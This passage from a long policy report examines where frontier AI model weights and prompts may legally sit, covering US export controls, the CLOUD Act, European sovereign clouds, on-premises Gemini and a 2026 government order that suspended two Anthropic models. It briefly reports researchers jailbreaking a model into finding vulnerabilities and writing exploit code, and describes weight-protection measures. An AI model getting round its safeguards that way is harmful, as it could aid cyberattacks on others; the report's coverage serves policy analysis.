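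BIS never enforced the control on weights. In May 2025, before the main compliance date, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS called this a rescission but left the text in the regulations. In February 2026, it submitted a final rule for White House review that was expected to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it withdrew the submission on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

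Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found that in mid-2026 BIS had not formally rescinded the rule and was still not enforcing it. A decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in mid-2026, but no official was enforcing it. It did not prevent OpenAI from sending weights to the UAE or require OpenAI to meet any particular security standard there. A later administration might be able to start enforcing it without writing a new rule, though companies that had relied on the 2025 instruction would surely object.

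### Chips without a licence, weights without public terms

A BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 made it much easier to bring chips into the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets UAE government agencies import advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Anthropic is not on the list. G42 and its affiliate Core42 have the same permission until 6 April 2027.

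The rule excludes state-owned corporations from the permission for government agencies, so a state-owned company other than G42 or Core42 still needs a licence or its own approval from BIS. This makes the rule narrower than Just Security suggests when it writes that "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of chips. Other American controls on who may use the chips, and for what, also remain in force.

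Just Security's argument about security conditions is stronger. The Commerce Department had attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the chips it approved in November 2025. A company that no longer needs a licence does not have to accept such conditions for its next shipment. Just Security argues that the change reduces the US government's visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make it harder to protect weights from cyber theft. The July rule contains no security standard for sites that hold model weights, and its list of controlled items does not include the category that BIS created for weights in 2025.

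OpenAI could impose stricter terms through its own contracts. When it announced Stargate UAE, it described the project as closely coordinated with the US government and promised to help allies get AI "responsibly and securely". It did not say who would administer the servers, where it would keep the decryption keys, or whether G42's employees could enter the rooms holding its equipment. The safety of the weights depends more on these details than on the size of the campus.

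The US government will soon have another chance to ask for such terms. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their permission. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give the US government more control over the company, but it would also complicate any future rule based on headquarters, because a company that still ran its data centres in Abu Dhabi could then qualify as American.

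## Europe: local operators and disconnected data centres

The nationality of the company that runs a data centre matters in Europe as well as in the Gulf. Since February 2025, a hospital in Munich that uses OpenAI's API has been able to keep inference in Europe. Some European buyers, especially public bodies, still object that American authorities can order OpenAI, as an American company, to hand over data it controls in Germany.

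### What the CLOUD Act covers

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not apply to data on a server in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The US Congress reversed that result in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

The US CLOUD Act applies to companies that provide communication services or remote computing, including cloud storage. They must disclose the contents of communications and records about their customers that are in their "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. Investigators still need the warrant, court order or subpoena that American law requires for each type of data. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the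 law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the act.

In Europe, an American provider may face conflicting duties, because under the GDPR a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. Microsoft and AWS have promised to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR, and to contest any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues treat these promises as an admission that the companies' technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, who runs legal affairs for Microsoft in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he added that this had never happened.

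The act's wording fits prompts much better than weights. A prompt that a cloud company stores for a hospital is a customer's content, but OpenAI's weights on its own servers are neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer. That could change if OpenAI rented the servers from Microsoft. OpenAI would then be Microsoft's customer, and an investigator might argue that the weights were OpenAI's stored content.

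This hardly matters to an American developer, because it keeps copies of its weights in the United States, where authorities have other legal means of demanding them. A European developer with a secret model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt would have more reason to worry.

### A local company runs the cloud

The simplest response to the CLOUD Act is to let customers hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets them keep the keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw access at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This works well for archived data but not for inference, which needs the prompt in plaintext.

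A stronger response is to have a local company run the cloud. In France, the defence group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini, runs one built on Microsoft's. Both S3NS and Bleu have sought SecNumCloud, France's highest qualification for cloud security, which requires data to remain under European jurisdiction.

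The local company manages the administrators' accounts. If Google cannot log in to S3NS, it does not control the data, so an American order addressed to Google should not produce any. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a jurisdictional "shield" against requests under the CLOUD Act.

AWS has kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries. The cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS, and only EU residents working in the EU operate it. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the French clouds. An American court may be able to order a parent company to produce what its subsidiary holds, even if the subsidiary's staff all live in the EU.

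OpenAI for Germany would apply the French approach to a frontier model. The German software company SAP announced the project with OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026 (SAP, 2025). It is for employees of governments, public administrations and research institutions. The service is to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure software, and SAP has committed to adding GPUs for it, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*.

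These announcements describe a plan and do not show that any ministry is using the service. They also leave unclear who would control the machines. TechRadar describes Delos as "hosted on Microsoft Azure", while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Azure "the platform for Delos Cloud". Delos could be renting machines that Microsoft administers and therefore controls, or it could be running Azure software on its own machines with its own staff, which would make Microsoft only a software supplier.

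OpenAI's weights would have to be in the data centre where Delos's GPUs process the ministry's prompts.

Administrator access is harder to settle, because protecting the ministry's prompts conflicts with protecting OpenAI's weights. To put the prompts beyond the reach of an American order, Delos would have to keep both OpenAI's and Microsoft's staff out of the running system. OpenAI would then depend on Delos's administrators not to copy the weights. If OpenAI's engineers in California kept access, they could monitor the weights, but they might also be able to read the prompts, which would bring back the objection under the CLOUD Act. Enclaves could ease this conflict by hiding the weights from Delos's administrators, if the hardware works as intended.

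Even a well-run local operator would not remove every American influence. SAP does a lot of business in the United States, so an American court might claim jurisdiction over SAP and ask whether it controls the data Delos holds. The American government could also forbid Microsoft or OpenAI from supplying updates. Delos might be able to keep running the existing software for some time, but it could not replace an ageing model with OpenAI's next one.

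### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google lets some customers run Gemini, its family of frontier models, in their own buildings. The service is part of Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud software for sites outside its data centres. Google announced the plan in April 2025 (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). By August it had released Gemini for "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to the internet or to Google, and had begun a preview for connected sites (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

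A bank that chooses the connected edition first buys a server. Google Cloud accepts only a particular Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and fixed amounts of memory and storage. The bank installs it, sends Google the server's identification numbers and orders the model. A Google technician visits to install and configure the software. The bank's programs then send prompts to the machine over the local network.

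One server is a complete deployment. Its GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so if Google keeps all the model's weights in GPU memory, they must take up less than that. Mistral Large 4, at 1,050 GB, would just fit.

Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the bank buys and maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The bank's technicians can therefore open the machine that holds Google's model weights. To protect the weights, Google runs the model in confidential virtual machines, a form of enclave, and uses attestation to check which software is running. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes these measures as protecting both the weights and the prompts while they are in use.

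Attestation needs a constant internet connection, which Google Cloud describes as a "heartbeat" between the server and Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. An attacker who cut the server off from Google would have about half an hour before the model stopped.

This protection makes the bank less independent. If its internet connection failed for an afternoon, its assistant would stop working even though the customer's data and the model were in the same room. Google could presumably also stop the service by refusing to complete the check, whether because of an unpaid bill or an order from the US government. A European bank that bought the server to avoid an American "kill switch" would therefore still be subject to one.

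The range of models is also limited. Google Cloud lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this product, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, although Shirodkar had promoted Gemini's ability to handle a million. In April 2026, Sambi announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for connected customers with newer NVIDIA chips (*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* names Gemini 3 Flash as one of the models coming to its servers. Flash models are the smaller, faster Gemini models, so stealing one would not give a thief Google's most capable model.

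### Running a site with no connection to Google

An air-gapped site cannot download anything directly. Google first checks that the building has enough space, power and cooling, and a hardware supplier delivers the racks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, someone then downloads the software on a machine with internet access, carries it into the site on a portable drive and uploads it. The customer checks the copy by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file, and comparing it with the expected value.

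A matching checksum shows that the file arrived undamaged, but it does not hide the contents. If Gemini's weights travelled on such a drive, Google would also have to encrypt them. Google's instructions cover the platform as a whole and do not mention Gemini.

Google Cloud's public list, *Available Generative AI models*, has only two models for air-gapped sites, both embedding models, even though Shirodkar and Sambi each wrote that Gemini was available there. Google may give the details only to customers, since the US government has approved the platform for Secret and Top Secret work and suppliers to intelligence agencies rarely publish installation manuals.

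According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer can choose whether Google, a local partner or both operate the site, and can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearances. For a smaller portable version, Google Cloud or its delegates install the system and hand it over to the customer, who is then responsible for updates and monitoring.

A security-cleared local team that installs updates and can run the site without Google comes close to operational sovereignty. If Google stopped cooperating, the team could keep using its existing model, at least until the hardware failed or the licence ran out. It could not get a newer Gemini model or fix faults in Google's software that only Google understood.

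Google cannot approve each restart remotely when the data centre has no connection. The mechanism that unlocks the weights has to work on site, so Google must rely on the hardware, the guards and the contract to protect them. Most published detail on such protection is about confidential computing in general. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for instance, the platform operator manages the host machine, its firmware, the network and the storage, but must not have access to unencrypted weights, their keys or decrypted memory.

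Dell claims that on its servers for Gemini, models and data stay encrypted as they move from system memory to GPU memory. Once the GPU has decrypted the weights, the system is supposed to confine them to a part of the chip that the operator cannot read, though a government with the machine in its laboratory might still find a way to read them.

### What a reseller promises

Cirrascale, an American cloud company, began offering Gemini on single servers in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. He said tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a permanent marker, and the server must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To update the model, the customer either connects the server to Google over a private line or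 swaps it for a new one.

Some of these claims are hard to reconcile with Google's documentation. A fully disconnected server that lost its model in a power cut could reload it only if it also kept an encrypted copy on disk. Google's specification for the connected edition includes six drives, totalling about 92 TB, to store data for the virtual machines that serve the model.

Driggers also said that the server can run without any connection to Google. But he described a Google-certified Dell server that Cirrascale or the customer owns. That resembles the connected edition, which stops after 30 minutes offline, whereas Sambi writes that the air-gapped edition runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google may have agreed different terms with Cirrascale, but a buyer should ask for them in writing. A buyer should also ask for written confirmation of Driggers's assurance that "nothing's missing"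 from the model, because Google's list gives a shorter text limit.

Driggers's sales plan matters more for the spread of weights. He suggested placing private Gemini servers in smaller countries where Google has no data centre and data cannot leave the country. Cirrascale does not share a server between customers. If ten banks each put a server in their own building instead of sharing a site, Google's weights would be at ten sites, each with its own guards and technicians.

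### Hands, keys and logs

A developer that serves a model from its own systems can watch for misuse, as OpenAI does with its abuse logs. Google Distributed Cloud also keeps records, but mainly for the customer. SiliconANGLE mentions audit logs and detailed access controls, and Sambi describes a gateway that can log every inference call.

If a bank employee used a disconnected Gemini to plan a cyberattack, the bank's own security team would have to find the evidence. Nobody at Google could notice a dangerous pattern of use or suspend the account. An intelligence agency would see this isolation as a reason to buy the system.

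The table compares the arrangements. Its entries for OpenAI for Germany assume that Delos runs the machines itself and refuses foreign logins, but the announcements do not confirm either assumption.

| Arrangement | Who can touch the machines? | Who controls the keys to the weights? | What can the developer monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's European region | OpenAI's staff and any cloud company it rents from | OpenAI, possibly with that cloud company | Prompts and answers, within the agreed retention limits |
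| OpenAI for Germany, as planned | Delos's staff | Depends on the contract between OpenAI, SAP and Microsoft | Only what Delos passes on |
| Gemini, connected edition | The customer's staff; a Google technician at installation | Google, in effect, since the model stops without its attestation check | That approved software is running; prompts stay on the customer's network |
| Gemini, air-gapped edition | Google, a local partner or both, as the customer chooses | A mechanism at the site, because Google cannot approve restarts remotely | Nothing remotely |

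None of these customers owns the model. A ministry that uses Delos and a bank with a Gemini server on its premises both have only a licence to query one. The bank physically holds a machine that contains the weights, but Google has designed the machine so that the bank cannot use it without Google's permission.

### How the European Commission scores a cloud

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) gives public buyers in Europe a method for comparing such offers. It sets out 48 criteria for assessing cloud services, in eight categories: strategic; legal and jurisdictional; data and AI; operational; supply chain; technological; security and compliance; and environmental sustainability. The Commission first used the framework in its own tender for sovereign cloud services.

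The assessment produces an overall score based on the 48 criteria and a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) from 0 to 4. The European Commission (2026) labels level 2 "data sovereignty", level 3 "technological autonomy" and level 4 "full sovereignty". The public body that issues the tender chooses the minimum level (arc42, *EU CSF*). Without a minimum, a provider might make up for dependence on foreign software with good marks for, say, energy use.

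The categories separate qualities that the word "sovereign" combines. A data centre in Germany that OpenAI ran itself would do well on the location of data but less well on jurisdiction, because of the CLOUD Act. Delos would probably do better on the legal and operational criteria if its own staff controlled access. It would still be weak on the technological and supply chain criteria, since the cloud software, the model and probably the chips come from American companies. An air-gapped Gemini site run by Germans with security clearance would have much the same strengths and weaknesses, except that it would keep running if its connection with Google were broken.

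"Data and AI" is one of the framework's eight categories. The framework grades services that a public body buys, but it does not give the buyer rights over a model. A developer that would rather keep its weights in its home country can accept a lower grade or not bid.

The framework's direct effect is also limited, because it applies only to the Commission's own tenders. *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) suggested that the framework might preview how the planned Cloud and AI Development Act and its accompanying public procurement guidelines would define cloud sovereignty. If other public buyers had to apply similar tests, American developers would have a much stronger commercial reason to work with operators such as Delos, but still no legal duty to do so.

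### What remains of the dependence

Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the sovereignty products of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI in July 2026. They found benefits, including keeping data in the country and more local control over computing, but concluded that the products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them. For example, a ministry that moves from Microsoft's own cloud to Delos still relies on Microsoft's software, though no longer on its administrators.

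Changing supplier may not help much, because the strongest competitors are also American, so customers remain exposed to commercial decisions, American export controls and American rules on access to data. Meinhardt and colleagues cite OpenAI's decision to shelve Stargate UK, a data centre project that was part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI. Disconnected sites may not be entirely safe either. The brief notes doubts about how isolated some of them are, and a think tank has warned that many European defence agencies could be vulnerable to an American "kill switch".

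OpenAI answers this criticism by arguing that most countries cannot achieve true independence in AI models and should aim for access that suits their needs. The argument is persuasive about training, since few countries could afford to build a frontier model, but less so about possession, because a country can download an open-weight model it did not train.

Microsoft and AWS point to their promises to fight orders in court and pay compensation, which may deter careless disclosure but cannot make disclosed data secret again. Sambi claims that customers of Google Distributed Cloud need not compromise between AI innovation and sovereignty. That is fair with respect to where the prompts go, but connected customers still depend on Google, because their model stops after half an hour without it.

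NVIDIA sells countries the means to run their own AI systems, including chips, software and open-weight models. This sovereign AI business reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. A German ministry could run one of those models, or Mistral Large 4, on servers managed by its own staff, and no developer could switch it off. The ministry might have to accept a weaker model than OpenAI's or Google's best, and it would probably still buy the chips from NVIDIA.

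## Leaving the weights at home and sending the data abroad

A European ministry that brings an American frontier model into its country still depends on the company that supplies it. The ministry could instead leave the weights in the United States and send its prompts there, if it can make exporting the data acceptable. The ministry can remove personal details from each prompt before sending it, the provider can delete the prompt after answering it, or the two governments can agree to put the American data centre under the law of the ministry's country.

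### Deleting the prompt after the answer

Suppose a hospital in Munich keeps its patient records on its own servers and sends questions about them to a model in Ohio under a zero-retention contract. The records stay in Germany, but the prompt, which contains part of a patient's notes, goes to Ohio. A machine there holds it in readable form for a few seconds before the provider deletes it.

"Zero retention" isn't always literal, since providers often keep the KV cache for some minutes in case the user asks another question. The hospital's contract should specify whether this counts as retention.

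This arrangement works under a local-copy rule, and it can meet the Reserve Bank of India's deadline for deleting payment data. Under a conditional-transfer rule such as the GDPR's, the hospital still needs a legal ground, and quick deletion helps only when the hospital has to assess the risks. An export ban prohibits the arrangement.

Deletion protects customers against later demands for their data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told API customers with zero-retention agreements that the order did not affect them, since it had stored none of their data. But an authority with the right powers could order a provider to record a customer's future prompts, and a promise to delete them would not prevent that.

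Developers may also refuse zero retention for their most capable models. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company uses the data to research and counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The statement concedes that the policy has "real costs for us with customers".

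### Removing the patient from the question

The Munich hospital could also change what it sends. Suppose a doctor writes: "Anna Keller, 67, a retired judge from Rosenheim, takes warfarin. We started clarithromycin on Monday and her INR is now 5.6. She isn't bleeding. What should we do?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, the INR measures how much, and the antibiotic clarithromycin can strengthen the effect.

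A simple program can replace names, dates and places in the text with labels. Mrs Keller becomes PATIENT_1 from CITY_1, and the hospital keeps the list that connects the labels to her. The program has no rule for occupations, so "67, a retired judge" remains, and someone who knows the area might guess who she is.

A small language model running in the hospital could rewrite the question in general terms: "How should doctors manage an INR of 5.6 without bleeding in an older patient on warfarin who has just started clarithromycin?" The frontier model in Ohio answers this, and the small model applies the answer to Mrs Keller's record. Only the rewritten question and the general answer cross the border. The small model can be open-weight, so the hospital doesn't need any developer's secret weights.

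Rewriting can leave out something important. If Mrs Keller has a mechanical heart valve, reversing the warfarin too strongly could cause a dangerous clot. The small model has to judge that the valve matters and mention it, but the hospital wanted a frontier model because it did not trust a small one with such judgements.

*PAPILLON* (2025), a paper on combining local and remote models, tested this division of labour on 901 real chatbot conversations in which users had revealed personal details, for example in job applications and quoted emails. A local model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote each request, the remote GPT-4o-mini answered it, and the local model used the answer to write the final reply. Another language model judged whether this reply was at least as good as GPT-4o-mini's reply to the original request. The best version of the system met that standard for 85.5 per cent of requests and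 sent 7.5 per cent of the personal details to the remote model.

Those figures might be good enough for a company that wants to reduce its exposure, but not for a hospital under a data export ban. If its doctors' questions contained a million personal details a year, 75,000 would still go abroad. About one in seven replies was also worse than the remote model's own. The benchmark covered everyday requests to models that are now old, so it doesn't show how much quality a hospital would lose on hard medical questions.

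Better instructions to the models can improve the results. *GEPA* (2025) had a language model study failed attempts and revise the instructions. On the same benchmark, this raised a combined score for quality and privacy from about 81 to 92 out of 100 with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The combined score does not show how many details still leaked.

Counting leaked details may also understate the risk, because someone who already knows a few facts about a case may be able to recover the rest from a cleaned text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on descriptions of patients from medical examination questions and found that Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 per cent of the information. Adding a measured amount of random noise reduced the risk but made the texts much less useful. Mrs Keller's doctors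 face the same choice between privacy and usefulness, since the facts that identify her may be the ones that determine her treatment.

### When a coded record is still personal data

European law calls data "pseudonymised" when linking them to a person requires additional information, such as the hospital's list of labels. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when such data still count as personal.

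The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to a person. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

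The Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that a person's opinion is closely linked to that person, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. It also held that coded data may not be personal in the hands of a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. But the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. Since the SRB could identify the people who wrote the comments, it should have told them about Deloitte.

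Under the judgment, the Munich hospital has to tell patients that an AI provider may receive their data, however well it disguises the data. The provider's position is less certain, because it might be unable to identify Mrs Keller from the rewritten question but may know which doctor asked it and what else that doctor asked that week. That could give it more means of identifying her than Deloitte had of identifying a shareholder.

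The Court did not decide whether sending data that are anonymous only to the recipient counts as a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. The hospital could argue that it sends the provider no personal data, and a cautious regulator could answer that the data are still personal for the hospital. If the transfer rules apply, pseudonymisation still helps. In its 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board found no effective technical protection for readable data in a foreign cloud, but it accepted pseudonymisation as effective, provided that the exporter alone holds the additional information needed to identify the person and foreign authorities cannot single out that person using other information they may have.

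Outside Europe, the effect of de-identifying data depends on what each law protects. Vietnam's 2025 law does not cover de-identified data. China's law excludes only data that nobody can link to a person again, so a hospital that kept a list matching labels to patients would still be exporting personal information. India's rule on payment data protects transaction details as well as identities, so it would still apply to a payment after the customer's name was removed.

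### Data embassies

Estonia keeps many of its official registers only in digital form, so a cyberattack or an invasion could destroy the proof of who owns a house. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies there. Estonia put its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre and stored databases on them, including the population, land and business registers. Luxembourg provides the building, the power and the physical security. Its officials may not search or seize the servers, or enter the Estonian premises without permission. The arrangement is called a "data embassy" because these protections resemble those of a diplomatic mission, but they come from the 2017 agreement, not from the general treaty on embassies.

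The data leave Estonia's territory but remain under its law and control. A data embassy could therefore satisfy a government that worries mainly about foreign courts and police. It would not satisfy a rule that data stay in the country, such as India's requirement to store payment data "only in India", unless the home state made an exception. A bank cannot set up a data embassy alone, because the immunity comes from an agreement between states.

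Estonia describes its data embassy as a place for registers and backups, and there seems to be no public record of any data embassy running a frontier model. Running one would require both accelerators and weights. If Japan had a data embassy in Ohio and OpenAI put a model inside, the weights would stay in the United States, but in rooms that Japanese officials controlled and American police had promised not to enter. OpenAI could instead keep the accelerators in its own hall next door, but every prompt would have to leave the embassy, and the embassy's protection would cover only the stored data.

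Saudi Arabia has proposed offering similar protection to foreign customers on a larger scale. In April 2025 its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of site:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own data centre in the kingdom under an agreement between the two states.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the site, and the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia would apply.
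- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities had approved. Private companies could use this type without running a site.

The public consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and the draft had not become law by the end of that year.

The Saudi plan would spread model weights further. A German bank might be able to process its data in Riyadh under German law, but an American developer would first have to put a copy of its model's weights there. A data embassy avoids a new copy abroad only if its host country already has the weights.

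### The June 2026 directive

A customer that sends its prompts to the United States also depends on the American government's permission to use the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

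At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

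Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit one.

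The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon to operate, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and had not required a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

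On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

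*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a government can withdraw access to a frontier model within days, even from allies. It compares this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States.

*The Anthropic episode*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), disputes that the order was a kill switch aimed at Europe, since American users lost the models too. It suggests that the government used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. This reading is plausible for June 2026, but the next order might affect only foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect users' citizenship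 and nationality.

### Is a prompt from abroad an export?

American export law clearly covers sending controlled technology out of the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases technology to a foreigner there. The dispute over Fable was about whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as releasing technology, since the user receives text but not the weights.

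Several precedents suggest that giving foreign users remote access to a model is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

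The House of Representatives has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to control remote access to American goods, software and technology (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could argue that access may eventually give a foreign company much of what it would gain from the weights, because the company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. Neither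 theory fits the letter well, because it covered every use of the models, including harmless ones, and one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries such as China and Russia.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". No court settled the question. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable, arguing that no export classification covers cloud-hosted models. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

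BIS has since claimed wider power over remote access to chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence when data centres anywhere use advanced American chips to provide Chinese companies and some other customers with large amounts of computing power, with the threshold set at the equivalent of roughly 750 NVIDIA H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to earlier BIS advice that providing computing power is not subject to export controls. The rule does not settle whether a German hospital's prompt to Claude is an export. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

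### Whether a copy abroad would have escaped

Suppose AWS had already been running Fable 5 in Mumbai on 12 June 2026. The weights would have reached India before Lutnick's letter, which required a licence only for future exports and transfers. But the letter also covered release to any foreign person and in-country transfers, which in export law are changes of user or use within the same foreign country. If using the model counts as receiving it, every new Indian customer would have needed a licence, even if neither the prompts nor the weights left Mumbai.

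If the critics are right that using a model is not an export, the order should not have stopped customers from using the copy in Ohio, so the Mumbai copy would have given them no legal advantage. A foreign copy could even be easier to regulate. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, since they are the technology itself, and American export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. The November rule on chips already works this way. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require a new authorisation if the centre starts using them for the restricted purpose. BIS could try to write a similar rule for weights.

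The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so AWS, which held the Mumbai copy, might have argued that the letter did not bind it. But after the controls ended, Anthropic had to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft as well, so the shutdown had affected its partners' platforms. AWS is also an American company, and BIS could have sent it a separate letter the same evening.

An operator outside the United States could have resisted more easily. If Delos, the SAP subsidiary, held a model and its keys in Germany, the US government could not switch off its servers directly, though Delos would risk American penalties. Of the two Gemini editions, only the air-gapped one could keep running without Google's approval.

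Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a hedge. They warn that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and that China could restrict future ones. A model the customer has already downloaded would keep working even if the customer lost access to a hosted model or China restricted new releases. If the Munich hospital had been using a small local model to rewrite its questions, it would still have had that model on the night Fable disappeared, though it might not have trusted the model's answers about Mrs Keller's warfarin.

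## Hardware enclaves: hiding the data from the developer or the weights from the host

The Munich hospital disguised Mrs Keller's case because the model in Ohio needs a readable prompt, and the people who run a server can normally read whatever it processes. An enclave, an area of the machine isolated by hardware, is meant to keep them out. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

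An enclave in Ohio could hide the hospital's prompts from the American developer, while one in Munich could hide the developer's weights from the German company that runs the server.

### From start-up to encrypted reply

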